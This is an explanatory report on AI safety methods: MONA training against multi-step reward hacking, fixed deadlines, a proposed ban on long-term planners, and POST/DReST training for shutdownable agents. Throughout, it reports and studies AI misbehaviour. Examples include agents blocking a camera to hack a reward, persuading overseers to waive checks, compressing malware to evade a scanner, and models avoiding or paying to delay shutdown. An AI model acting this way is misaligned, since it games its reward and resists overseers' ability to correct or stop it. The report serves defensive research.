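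A persistent agent faces the harder version of this task whenever it writes to its memory file. If the purchasing agent makes a note about a phone call with a supplier, the note's value may not become clear for months. Ordinary training can reward the note after it proves useful, but under MONA the overseer has to guess in advance which details the agent will need.

Farquhar and colleagues also report an experiment that didn't work. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of coordinating but always went back to competing, just as they did under MONA. The researchers blamed the training setup, which had to handle two learners and much longer episodes. They may be right, but the failure means their evidence from language models comes entirely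 from two-step tasks.

### Blocking the camera

To study longer tasks, the researchers used a toy world called Camera Dropbox, a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole in one corner. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per move. The designers want it to push in only one box, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera with a box and then push both boxes into the hole undetected.

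The approval in this experiment came from an overseer program that had learned to push in only one box. Its approval for each position equaled the reward it would earn on average from there. Blocking the camera brought the overseer program no closer to finishing the task, so the move got no extra approval, even though the overseer had no information about the trick.

The researchers varied the optimization horizon from one step (MONA) to the full 50 steps of the episode (ordinary training). With accurate approval and a horizon of one, the agent pushed in a single box. As the horizon grew, it began to block the camera, first from starting positions where doing so took few moves and eventually from all of them.

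Real overseers make mistakes, so the researchers also added random errors to the approval. The agent then needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. This narrowed the range of horizons long enough to do the task but too short to cheat, though some safe range usually remained. Lindner recalled that horizons of about 5 to 15 steps worked, and he was surprised by how little the errors mattered.

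Random errors are probably the easiest to tolerate, because they don't favour any particular trick. Filan pointed out that people's mistakes tend to have a pattern. A reviewer who likes confident emails will push the purchasing agent in the same direction every time. Lindner agreed that consistent errors could be worse, and said it was an open question whether they would ever reward the first steps of a hack.

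Two tests help explain why MONA works here. In one, the researchers used four translucent boxes, and the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes the trick required, the longer the horizon could be without the agent discovering it. In the other, they used MONA to train an agent that always cheated. The agent stopped cheating and learned to push in one box, in about as many steps as an untrained agent needed. MONA therefore does more than steer an agent away from discovering the trick, since this agent already knew it.

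That second test is encouraging for developers who might want to apply MONA to a model after ordinary training. But the agent in the grid had only one habit to unlearn, and it showed that habit in every episode. A language model might have learned a trick that it rarely uses, and MONA training can't correct the trick if the model never uses it during that training.

### Approval that depends on results

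An overseer can try to improve its approval of a step by checking what happens next. Farquhar and colleagues tried this with the loan applications. After the agent wrote its summary, a fixed copy of the model made the loan decision, and the researchers used the result of that decision as the approval for the summary. Although they still trained the agent one step at a time, it learned to write summaries that made the copy's decisions depend on nationality.

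Cutting the link between steps had no effect here because the approval restored it. If a summary earns approval when the later decision scores well, the agent has a reason to influence that decision by any available means. In terms of the theorem, there is again a path from the action, through later events, to a reward that the agent optimizes.

The paper orders six sources of approval by how much they depend on results, with the safest first. Applied to the purchasing agent's request for a quote, they would work as follows:

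| Source of approval | At the firm | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer imagines finishing the job personally | A buyer asks whether the quote would help her negotiate | The agent can't use plans she couldn't carry out |
| The overseer judges the step, assuming the agent continues | She asks whether the quote is a good idea for an agent that can compare 200 suppliers | She may misjudge what the agent will do |
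| A stronger predictor judges it | A prediction market forecasts next year's savings | It may foresee the savings but not how the agent gets them |
| The overseer finishes the job in a simulation or in reality | She completes the purchase, and the firm scores the result | The agent can nudge her into completing a hack |
| The agent finishes the job in a simulation | Simulated suppliers reply to it | Any hack that works in the simulation earns approval |
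| The agent finishes the job in reality | The firm waits and measures the savings | This is ordinary reinforcement learning |

Farquhar and colleagues expect the second source to be the right choice in many cases, because people can often recognize a good plan they couldn't have produced or carried out. They used it in both language-model experiments.

The prediction market shows that more accurate foresight can make MONA less safe. Filan described a dangerous middle range of knowledge, where the overseer foresees that a step will lead to a high score but not how the agent will get it. An overseer who can't foresee the score gives the step no extra credit, and one who foresees both the score and the method can object.

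He suggested that this could happen when an agent sets up another optimizer. Suppose the purchasing agent proposes to hand its negotiations to an outside broker who keeps a share of any savings. The overseer can predict that the broker will save money, but not that the broker will do it by buying counterfeit valves. Forbidding such arrangements would be difficult, because nearly any request for help sets another person or program to work on a goal. Lindner accepted the example and said the team had no general method for avoiding the problem. He thought overseers would more often be at one end of the range or the other.

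That may hold for a human reviewer reading a single email. It is less convincing for a persistent agent that hires other agents for routine work, because the overseer would mostly see targets and prices. The overseer could ask for the broker's method along with the expected savings and refuse approval if the agent can't provide it.

Filan also raised Ngo's objection that an overseer who imagines the future can be won over by something in it. Lindner conceded that an agent with such a strategy could get the highest possible score under MONA. He doubted that training would produce one, because training improves an agent gradually, and the first small move towards the strategy would also have to earn approval. Filan gave the example of an AI that makes chemicals and happens to find one that leaves its overseer slightly dazed and happy. If the overseer foresees feeling good about the result and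 approves for that reason, each slightly stronger version earns a little more reward, so training could lead gradually to the bad outcome. Lindner replied only that this case seemed unlikely.

### Lengthening the horizon

Developers who find one step too restrictive can choose a point between MONA and ordinary training. In the paper's M-step version, training favours the action that leads to the highest expected value of

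r(t) + γ r(t+1) + … + γ^M r(t+M) + A(t+M+1)

The agent learns from the real rewards of the current step and the next M steps, and the overseer's approval covers everything after that. A larger M generally makes the agent more capable, because the overseer has less to foresee, but it also gives the agent more opportunity for multi-step hacks.

This limit is stricter than giving later rewards less weight, because rewards beyond it have no direct weight, however large they are. They can still have an indirect effect. Suppose each day is a step and the objective covers two days. Friday's reward doesn't count towards Wednesday's action, but it affects what the agent learns to do on Thursday, which then determines how much reward Wednesday's action gets. The researchers expect this to be less dangerous than optimizing for Friday directly, but they can't say much about it in general.

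They also cannot prove that a shorter horizon is always safer or a longer one always more effective. Suppose one path gives rewards of 1, then −10, then 100, and another gives −1, then 10, then −100. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the first path and ends with 91. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with 9, takes the second path, and ends with −91. An agent that looks three steps ahead takes the first path again. Similarly, an agent could happen to learn a multi-step hack because the first steps bring high immediate rewards. Farquhar and colleagues think this is much less likely than finding a hack through training that searches for it. That seems right, but it is a judgment about what real tasks are like.

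### A small follow-up with learned approval

In Camera Dropbox, the approval came from a program that could already do the task properly. A developer with such a program would hardly need to train another one. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (March 2026), the independent researcher Heath examined what happens when the overseer has to learn what to approve.

Heath started from the DeepMind team's released data. At the end of ordinary training, the agent hacked its reward in 91.5% of cases and did what the designers wanted in 7.7%. Under MONA, it never hacked its reward and did what the designers wanted in 99.9% of cases. These figures confirm the published result, but Heath didn't repeat the training to get them.

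For his own experiments, he trained two simple classifiers on examples of play. One estimated the probability that a move belonged to intended behaviour, and the other estimated the probability that it belonged to a hack. The approval was the first estimate minus the second. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time.

| Training | Hacked the reward | Did the intended task |
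|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, approval from a program that knows the task | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, learned approval (best run) | 0% | 11.9% |

The last row is little evidence about safety because, as Heath himself points out, an agent that fails at almost everything has few chances to cheat. His runs lasted between 768 and 3,072 training steps, compared with roughly a million in the original, and the best run used 1,536. With 650 times as much training, the agent might have learned the task, or learned to hack. Most of his settings had only one run, and he tested only this toy world. Heath, the sole author, presents the work as a small-budget pilot.

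The design of the classifiers also makes the result harder to build on. Someone has to label examples of hacking to train the second classifier, but MONA is supposed to help when nobody can recognize the hack. A better test would train the overseer only on work judged good by people who had never heard of the camera trick, and then give the agent a full-length training run.

### Strategies nobody foresees

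An agent trained with MONA can become better than its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove this for a simple case, in which the approval for a step is the total reward the overseer could expect to earn by taking over after it. Suppose the overseer is a buyer who would normally order from her usual supplier, for a result worth 6 points. She wouldn't think of asking a competitor for a quote first, but she can see that she would reach 8 points if somebody did. An agent that imitates her gets 6, while one that picks the steps she rates most highly gets 8. The theorem guarantees that the agent does at least as well as the overseer from every position, provided that her estimates are accurate and the training finds the steps she rates most highly.

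The agent can't learn to take a step whose value the overseer doesn't see. The paper's example is AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game of its 2016 Go match against the champion Lee Sedol. The move baffled experts but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think a program trained with MONA would probably never have played it, because no overseer would have approved.

Filan, who follows computer Go, wasn't sure. In the video of the match, Lee and the commentators treat the move as strange but don't dismiss it, so a panel of top players might have given it a fair score. He thought some of the openings Go programs have since discovered were better examples, because each looks bad until you work through about ten more moves. Even then, an overseer could often see the point by looking ten moves ahead, a small part of a typical game of about 200 moves. He proposed an experiment in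 which a Go program would get its approval from a model of a good amateur. The strength it reached would show how far an agent can surpass its overseer. Lindner liked the idea, and the experiment would be a much better guide to how much MONA limits an agent's performance than any argument from a single move.

Lindner expected that MONA could produce systems well beyond human level, though not as capable as the best that ordinary training might achieve. He often reads research proposals that he couldn't have written but can immediately see are good, so an agent trained on such judgments might become a better researcher than he is.

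How much MONA hurts a developer's competitiveness depends on the kind of work. Because the reward was flawed in both language-model experiments, the MONA agent scored lower on it but did the actual job better. When a program can reliably check the result, as in much of coding and mathematics, there is less reward hacking to prevent, so a developer who uses MONA gives up useful discoveries for little benefit. But if success is vague or slow to confirm, as in most of a firm's dealings with its suppliers, ordinary training may mostly teach the agent to look good, and the overseer's foresight could be a better guide than the flawed results it replaces. The argument that integrated agents will win through open-ended trial and error is therefore strongest in areas where results can be scored reliably.

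### How much work counts as one step

MONA was designed for agents, so it doesn't need the system to be a bounded service. A persistent agent can keep its memory and tools and work towards a goal months away, as long as the steps stay small and the overseer approves of them.

Lindner gave the example of a research agent. Developers could let it work for an hour and ask whether it was approaching the problem well, instead of letting it work for a day and scoring the result. As a general rule, he would choose the longest step in which the model can't cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people couldn't undo. The paper adds that the overseer must be able to judge the whole step accurately.

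The right step length therefore shrinks as agents become more capable, since an agent that works several times faster than a person can do much more in an hour. Suppose the purchasing agent needs twenty minutes to talk the finance manager into a waiver. With ten-minute steps, the overseer scores the persuasion separately from the faster invoicing that follows, so the reward for the invoicing can't reinforce the persuasion. With one-hour steps, the persuasion and forty minutes of fast invoicing fall in the same step, and the reward for the invoicing reinforces both. The hack now fits within a single step, and MONA does nothing to prevent single-step hacks.

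Shorter steps mean more judgments. Suppose a developer trains the agent on 10,000 simulated working weeks of 40 hours each. One-hour steps would give 400,000 steps to score, and ten-minute steps would give 2.4 million. At five minutes per step, scoring even the one-hour steps would take people about 33,000 hours, or roughly 18 years of one person's full-time work. Developers would have to let a model do most of the scoring, and some current models are already very good at producing what an AI grader rates highly. Single-step hacking could then be the main remaining problem, and developers would need to work separately on making the grader harder to fool.

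Lindner expected single-step hacks to be less severe and easier to fix than multi-step ones, because an agent can do less in one step and has less opportunity to lead people into situations they don't understand. This is plausible for writing an email or a short program, but less clear for a step that ends with signing a three-year contract. The firm might therefore decide what counts as one step by what the action commits it to, as well as by how long it takes.

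### Advice for early 2025, and use since then

Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to use MONA on the systems of early 2025. They thought those agents were too weak, and their work too low in stakes, to justify the loss of performance. Developers could still find and correct most reward hacking. They intended MONA for later systems whose hacks people might fail to notice or be unable to fix in time, and they wanted to study it before it was needed.

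They made an exception for developers who can't tolerate even rare hidden violations of a safety property and don't fully trust the monitor that checks for them. These developers may need MONA sooner. Ordinary training against a weak monitor teaches an agent to get past it. For example, an agent trained to make money might discover that it can send out malicious software, and then learn to compress the code so that a scanner misses it. Under MONA, compressing the code would earn no extra reward unless the overseer thought it was useful.

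The advice is now well over a year old, and METR's measurements suggest that agents have become far more capable since then. Whether developers should now use MONA depends on how often they miss serious reward hacking, which is hard to estimate from the cases they catch.

No developer appears to have reported training a large agent with MONA. In June 2025, Lindner said the team had hoped to produce realistic demonstrations but hadn't managed to, partly because reinforcement learning over many steps barely worked on language models when the project began. He expected it to be much easier by the time he spoke. Heath's pilot, nine months later, still used the toy grid. But developers have long trained chatbots with something close to MONA. In the usual form of training on human feedback, people rate single responses and the model learns to produce responses they rate highly, without regard to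 the rest of the conversation. According to Lindner, this is "basically MONA already". It shows that approval of single steps can work at scale when each step is one answer to a question, but an overseer approving steps in a week of purchasing has to foresee much more.

### Keeping results out of the approval

A developer can apply the main idea to a persistent agent by requiring, in training, that the agent's foresight come from approval an overseer gives before the results arrive. For the purchasing agent, the reviewer would see the email and the history of the negotiation, but not the supplier's reply. As with the queue of batches, the score would be final, but the agent could send the email without waiting for it, as long as the reply never reaches the reviewer who scores that email.

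The reviewer can read the reply when judging the next email. A reviewer who judged one step poorly can therefore help the agent recover at the next, and the agent can respond to events like any other agent.

Results can also affect the agent's training indirectly, if the reviewer was trained on them. Suppose the developer trains a model to act as the reviewer by having it predict which emails led to savings. If the agent got some of those savings through waived checks, the reviewer will learn to approve of requests for waivers, and one-step training will pass that preference on to the agent. It would be safer to train the reviewer on purchases that human buyers made before the agent existed, since the agent can't have influenced those results. But those purchases will become outdated, and they contain no examples of what only an agent can do.

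When the agent does something that works unexpectedly well, the developer should try to find out why instead of simply rewarding it. Suppose the agent orders castings from a small foundry that the reviewer had marked down, and the cracking stops. A person who investigates may find that the foundry cools its castings more slowly. The developer can then add this to the reviewer's instructions so that future approvals take it into account. If nobody can find the reason, the agent doesn't learn to repeat the choice. The firm might then lose a good supplier that a competitor would keep if its agent learned directly from results.

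## Limits on planning length and indifference to running time

MONA changes what an agent learns from, but it doesn't limit how long the agent runs. A simpler measure is to set a time when the run must end, without changing the training. The firm could start its purchasing agent on Monday morning and have the software stop it at 6 p.m. on Friday.

### A fixed deadline

Developers can put a deadline in the software or in the agent's goal. A software deadline is easy to impose on any agent because a separate program ends the process at the set time, but it doesn't change what the agent is trying to achieve. An agent with the goal of keeping a factory supplied next year would have a reason to reschedule the stop, or to leave instructions for another system to follow after the deadline.

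If the goal itself covers only what happens before six on Friday, those reasons disappear. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, call this a shutdown timer and credit the idea to a 2022 proposal by David Dalrymple. As with short episodes, training may not produce such a goal. The time limit would also remove some reasons to be careful, because the agent would lose nothing by ordering cheap valves that will crack on Monday.

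Even a perfect time limit leaves the agent with a reason to avoid being stopped early. Suppose the agent does one unit of useful work per hour, the finance manager decides to stop it halfway through its run, and preventing this would take ten hours away from that work.

| Permitted run | Work lost if the manager stops it halfway | Net gain from preventing the stop |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 4 | −6 |
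| 20 hours | 10 | 0 |
| 1 week (168 hours) | 84 | 74 |
| 30 days (720 hours) | 360 | 350 |

With these invented figures, interfering becomes worthwhile once the permitted run is longer than 20 hours. Thornley and colleagues think a timer would help, but doubt that any duration is both long enough to keep the agent capable and short enough to be safe. Progress in AI makes such a duration harder to find, because the jobs worth giving to an agent are getting longer and a faster agent needs less time to do damage.

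Ending an agent's process may not end its work either. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026), a paper on environments for testing agents, notes that tasks the agent has delegated to another agent, actions it has scheduled, and programs it has launched can all continue. A program might even be set to start a task when the agent's regular signal stops, so that stopping the agent triggers the task. The paper proposes recording everything each agent starts or delegates, along with the permissions involved, in a log the agents can't alter.

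A firm can apply the same idea by putting deadlines on permissions as well as on the process. If the agent's payment key expires at six on Friday, a helper program that relies on it can't pay anyone on Saturday, no matter who started the program. The firm would have to renew the key for legitimate work over the weekend, and letting the key expire wouldn't cancel an order that a supplier had already accepted.

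### A proposed ban on long-term planners

A deadline that one firm sets for itself does not bind other firms. In April 2024, Michael Cohen, the first author of the work on BoMAI, proposed a legal limit in the journal *Science* with Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell. Their proposal, *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, would forbid developers to build sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents". These include systems trained by reinforcement learning to collect reward over a long period, and any other system that plans towards a goal over a similar period.

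Cohen, Kolt and colleagues start from the extreme reward hacking that BoMAI was meant to prevent, in which a learner takes control of its own reward. They argue that long-term planners in general have an incentive to deceive people and escape their control, and that tests are unlikely to reveal this incentive in a sufficiently capable agent. An agent with plans for next year has good reason to behave well during a test this week. If nobody can test such a system safely, requiring it to pass tests before release offers no protection, so Cohen, Kolt and colleagues would bar developers from building it.

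To enforce the ban, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues propose mandatory reporting and controls on the resources needed to build these agents, so that regulators would act before an agent exists rather than have to catch it misbehaving. It is hard to define "long-term" and "sufficiently capable". A week of planning may be harmless in an agent that buys valves but dangerous in one that can break into other companies' computers. Firms can also assemble a long-term planner from parts that plan only briefly. A developer might sell a model that plans only one day ahead, but if the purchasing agent built on it writes the next day's aims in a memory file, that agent may pursue a plan for months.

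A later proposal, *Position* (2025), argues that regulation should depend on the sequences of actions an agent takes autonomously. These are easier to observe than the length of a plan, which is partly hidden inside the model. A regulator could check them in the agent's records, for example by counting the actions since a person last approved one. Meanwhile, developers have moved towards the systems that the *Science* proposal would restrict, though whether any current agent is "sufficiently capable" depends on a threshold that regulators would still have to set.

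### When an agent would interfere with its off switch

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has worked on an alternative that sets no deadline. He starts with a theorem about when agents interfere with attempts to shut them down. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) restates the theorem in order to criticize it.

Imagine that the finance manager may press a button that shuts the purchasing agent down, and the agent thinks there is a 30% chance of this. It can leave the button alone, do something that lowers the chance to 5%, or do something that raises it to 90%. Thornley makes six assumptions about the agent. Five of them are fairly standard in decision theory:

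- Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- It favours a higher chance of the outcome it prefers.
- It doesn't mind shifts of probability between outcomes to which it is indifferent.
- It plans by predicting what it would choose later.

The sixth assumption is that the agent cares about interference with the button only because of its consequences.

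Under these assumptions, an agent will reliably prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without the press, and will reliably cause the press if it prefers what it expects to happen afterward. An agent that can do more of its work by continuing to run therefore has a reason to resist shutdown, whatever the work is. Thornley and colleagues point out that an agent that would rather be off might misbehave on purpose to make people shut it down.

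One proposed solution, called utility indifference, is for developers to add a correcting term to the agent's goal so that the expected value of shutdown always equals the expected value of continuing. Thornley and colleagues object that the agent would then act as if shutdown couldn't happen. The purchasing agent would have no reason to keep its off switch working, or to leave the orders so that someone else could take them over.

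### Preferences only between runs of the same length

Thornley's own solution is to give the agent no preference at all between runs that end at different times. He calls the full course of a run, up to the moment of shutdown, a trajectory. An agent satisfies Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST, if

1. it has a preference between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, and
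2. it has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

"Preference" here describes behaviour. The agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and it has no preference if it would choose between them at random.

Lacking a preference between two things is different from rating them as equally good. Take three runs of the purchasing agent: a one-week run that saves 3,000 euros, a one-month run that saves 5,000, and a one-month run that saves 6,000. A POST agent always chooses the 6,000-euro run over the 5,000-euro run, because they are equally long. But it chooses at random between the one-week run and either of the others. If it rated the one-week run as equal to the 5,000-euro run, it would have to prefer the 6,000-euro run to both, and would then have a reason to make its run longer.

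Thornley and colleagues address the worry that an agent that picks its running time at random would also choose at random whether to resist shutdown. They answer that in real use the agent hardly ever chooses a definite length. It chooses between actions that each leave some chance of stopping early and some chance of stopping late. For those choices, POST together with other conditions implies a property called Neutrality, which means the agent never accepts worse results at the available run lengths just to make some lengths more likely than others.

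They explain the step from POST to Neutrality by comparing the agent to a person who freely decides between two options by flipping a coin, then pays to bias the coin, when the person could have chosen the favoured option for nothing. An agent that turns down free chances to change its running time but gives something up for other such chances would be making the same mistake, and they expect training for competence to remove it. They described this argument as somewhat speculative and planned to test it.

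Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, explain a stronger version, Neutrality+, with a formula. For each possible length l, let u(X | l) be how good option X is if the run turns out to last that long. The agent chooses X over Y whenever

u(X | l₁) + u(X | l₂) + … > u(Y | l₁) + u(Y | l₂) + …

The agent's objective doesn't include the probabilities of different running times, so the agent gains nothing by changing them. It behaves roughly like a person who is certain that nothing they do can affect when they will die. Such a person still has reasons to work well and to prepare for both a short life and a long one.

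The October 2026 version of *Towards shutdownable agents* gives a numerical example in which an assistant summarizing a legal case may be shut down early or late. The assistant can spend some of its time writing a script that makes a late shutdown more likely, but doing so makes its summary worse.

| | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't write the script | 65% chance, score 3 | 35% chance, score 9 | 5.1 |
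| Write the script | 25% chance, score 1 | 75% chance, score 7 | 5.5 |

An ordinary agent that maximizes its expected score writes the script. A neutral agent doesn't, because the script lowers its score by two points no matter when the shutdown comes. In the formula, the totals are 3 + 9 = 12 without the script and 1 + 7 = 8 with it.

A neutral agent can still delay its shutdown as a side effect. It would write the script if doing so raised its score at both lengths, even if the script also delayed shutdown. The purchasing agent might copy itself to a second server because two copies compare quotes faster. It would then be harder to switch off, even though it had given up none of its score to bring that about.

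### A reward that favours varied run lengths

Training an agent to satisfy POST requires a reward that makes it vary its running time without making it careless about the work. Thornley and colleagues use a method called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent plays the same short task many times, in a series of "mini-episodes". In mini-episode i, the reward for collecting a coin of value c is

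λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × (c / m)

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, which they set to 0.9. The variable a is the number of times the agent has already chosen its current run length in the series, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most the agent could have collected in a run of the length it chose. The fraction c/m rewards good work for the time available. The factor in front shrinks each time the agent repeats a length, and the term (i − 1)/k compensates for unavoidable repetition as the series goes on.

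With two lengths, k is 2. If the agent collects the maximum each time, c/m is 1 and only the factor matters:

| Mini-episode | Always the long run | Short and long in turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 1.05 |
| Total | 3.70 | 4.11 |

Alternating between the two lengths would earn the most, but the agent can't do this because the training setup hides its previous choices, making every mini-episode look like the first. It therefore does best by choosing each length with probability one half, which earns 4.01 on average over four mini-episodes. The advantage of choosing randomly grows with the number of mini-episodes. Over 64, the number used in the first experiments, random choice earns about 67, while always choosing the long run earns about 19. Thornley and colleagues prove that any policy that earns the highest expected total over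 more than one mini-episode performs as well as possible at each length and chooses as randomly as possible between lengths.

### Coins in a grid

The first tests of DReST used very simple agents. In the main example, an agent has four steps to move around a small grid and can enter one square that delays shutdown by another four. Coins worth 1, 2 and 3 lie on the grid, and the agent can reach the most valuable one only if it delays shutdown.

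Thornley and colleagues trained ten ordinary agents, rewarded only for the value of the coins they collected, and ten agents with DReST. The ordinary agents learned to take the delay almost every time. The DReST agents took it about half the time, collecting the 3-point coin when they did and the 2-point coin when they didn't. They learned to collect coins well with about as much training as the ordinary agents.

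Two scores measure the results. Usefulness is the share of the best possible total that the agent collects, given the run length it chose. Neutrality, as a score, is the entropy of the agent's choices,

−Σ p(l) log₂ p(l)

where p(l) is the probability of choosing length l. With two lengths, it ranges from 0 for an agent that always chooses the same one to 1 for an even split. The DReST agents came close to the maximum on both.

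The formula needs m, the best result an agent could achieve in the time it runs, but nobody knows m for a real week-long job. Thornley and colleagues therefore tried leaving m out and making one run length more valuable than the other. The neutrality score stayed above 0.5 even when that length was worth ten times as much. A rough estimate of m may therefore be enough, although an agent that chooses one length 89% of the time still scores 0.5.

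Each of these agents learned a table of choices for a single grid. Cullen and colleagues used two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, to train neural networks on many grids, then tested the networks on grid designs not used in training.

| Agent | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, PPO | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| Ordinary training, A2C | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| DReST, PPO | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| DReST, A2C | 0.77 | 0.74 |

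The DReST agents also scored higher on usefulness, which surprised the researchers. The ordinary agents had done better on the training grids, so the likely explanation is that random choices kept the DReST agents from memorizing those grids. This helped in a coin game, but there is little reason to expect the same benefit in a large model trained on many kinds of work.

### Language models that choose when to stop

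The April 2026 version of the language-model experiments reported near-perfect results, with a neutrality score of 0.96. Cullen and colleagues later found that the order in which they listed the options partly explained these results. For the October update of *Towards shutdownable agents*, they repeated the experiments with four larger models, shuffled the options and let the models reason before answering.

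Each training question described a job, such as analysing a dataset for an economist, and usually offered four options that combined an early or late shutdown with stronger or weaker work by that time. DReST rewarded the models for varying the shutdown time and always choosing the stronger work. On kinds of jobs they hadn't trained on, their neutrality scores rose from at most 0.23 before training to between 0.65 and 0.88 after it. Because the researchers collected only eight answers per question, even perfectly random choices would score about 0.90. The models chose the stronger work nearly every time.

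The more important test was whether the models would also become neutral when the shutdown time was uncertain, a situation they hadn't practised. They answered 500 questions like the one about the legal summary, where paying to delay shutdown always raised the expected score. In a second set of 300 questions, the increase was small. The table shows the share of answers in which the models chose to pay for the delay, where "ordinary" means training on the job's score alone.

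| Model | Main test, ordinary | Main test, DReST | Small gain, ordinary | Small gain, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

DReST made every model less willing to pay to delay shutdown, which supports the prediction that training for POST moves an agent towards Neutrality. But a fully neutral model would never pay, and all four models still paid in about two-thirds or more of their answers on the main test. A firm couldn't rely on an off switch if its agent would pay that often to delay it.

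The training might also have made the models more random in general, which would push their answers to a two-option question towards 50%. That can't explain why Qwen and Granite fell below 50% when the gain was small, though Granite only just did. Other checks also count against it. The models still refused to delay shutdown in at least 92% of cases when doing so lowered both the expected score and the quality of the work, and they almost never gave anything up to bring shutdown forward. When delaying shutdown improved the work itself, they did so at least 95% of the time. Neutrality allows this, but these are also the cases in which the purchasing agent would copy itself to a second server.

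### Is the problem as hard as the theorem suggests?

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that agents need such an unusual pattern of preferences. He examines the claim that it is hard to build a competent agent that would accept shutdown when its actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe, and argues that the usual arguments for it need further assumptions.

Thorstad mainly objects that Thornley's theorem leaves out the request to stop. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than drop it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent might prefer to keep working until someone asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop. The request also provides evidence, so if the finance manager urgently tells the purchasing agent to stop, the agent should think it more likely that continuing will do harm. An agent that cares about people's wishes would also prefer not to disable a button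 after a person had asked it to stop, which would make Thornley's sixth assumption false.

This is a good reason not to treat the theorem as a prediction about every capable agent, but it is a weaker reason to do without POST, because it relies on the agent caring about what people want. Thornley and colleagues intend Neutrality as a second line of defence for an agent whose goals have turned out wrong. They make the same point about a related proposal, in which the agent is unsure of its goal and treats a shutdown request as information about it. They say this seems to require an agent that already has the right goal. Thorstad replies to this kind of worry that an agent that sometimes disobeys is far from one so indifferent to people that it would cause a catastrophe after a clear warning. That is probably true of the worst cases, but a firm also needs the off switch to work when the agent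 is merely convinced that the manager has misread an invoice.

Thorstad also examines a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. They assume that an agent is equally likely to have learned any goal that fits its training, and show that in some unfamiliar situations most such goals favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad answers that training carries over to new situations. For example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one just because albino snakes are new to it.

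The experimental evidence is mixed. Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Three of the most capable, OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4, which needed much stronger wording. A Google DeepMind team later found that explaining how to comply, or why the shutdown was happening, eliminated the resistance in three leading models. Thorstad concludes that much of the behaviour came from unclear instructions, and that a single task with no serious harm at stake can't show what agents would do in a catastrophe. Both conclusions seem fair, but the models date from 2025, and stopping partway through a maths quiz loses far less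 work than stopping three weeks into a job.

### What neutrality costs

Thorstad also objects that POST makes agents worse at their tasks. In his example, a run lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button. An ordinary agent presses it and collects every coin. A neutral agent presses it only half the time but still gets a perfect usefulness score, because the score compares each run only with others of the same length.

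If the short run is worth 1 point and the long run 2, the neutral agent averages 1.5 points and the ordinary agent gets 2. If the long run is worth 100, the neutral agent averages 50.5 and the ordinary agent gets 100. Thorstad notes that designers can make the loss as large as they like by adding coins to the long run, but the share lost depends on the number of possible lengths. With two equally likely lengths, the neutral agent gets at least half of the best total. With ten, only one of which is worth much, it could get as little as a tenth.

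This drawback applies when the agent can choose its running time with certainty. In real use, according to Thornley, it chooses between uncertain prospects and no longer tosses a coin. Instead, it passes up worthwhile ways of extending its run. In the legal example, this reduces the expected score from 5.5 to 5.1, or about 7%. The loss could be much larger for a persistent agent. If the purchasing agent were neutral and its server contract expired during a negotiation, it wouldn't spend even an hour renewing the contract merely to keep running.

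The firm can recover some of that loss by letting someone other than the agent decide how long it runs. A person or a separate program could renew the server, extend the deadline and decide when to give a job another week. The agent would do its best in the time it had. This suits a firm that already reviews its contracts every month, but it would be awkward for an agent that maintains remote equipment, where nobody else is available to keep the agent running.

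*Towards shutdownable agents* acknowledges that its usefulness score doesn't measure usefulness in the ordinary sense. Thornley has argued in theory that neutral agents can be useful in the ordinary sense too, but no experiment has yet tested this. Until someone compares the total work that neutral and ordinary agents do on the same jobs, neither Thornley nor Thorstad can say how much usefulness is lost by making agents neutral.

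### From questions to working agents

A deadline suits a bounded service, which stops anyway, but Thornley designed POST for agents that pursue goals in the wider world. It places no limit on memory, tools or the length of a run. *Towards shutdownable agents* suggests that companies could add POST to their existing training tasks by giving the agent visible ways to affect its running time, such as asking for more time or spending resources to stay in operation, and applying DReST. Training might instil POST more reliably than good goals, because run length is easy to measure and the rule is simple compared with everything people want from an agent, but this is still a hypothesis.

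Repeating a task is easy when the task is a single question. For a week-long job, the 32 repetitions used in these experiments would mean simulating the week 32 times from the same starting point, with suppliers who behave the same way each time. The agent must also be unable to tell which run lengths it chose before. This is easy to arrange in a grid but harder when the agent keeps notes.

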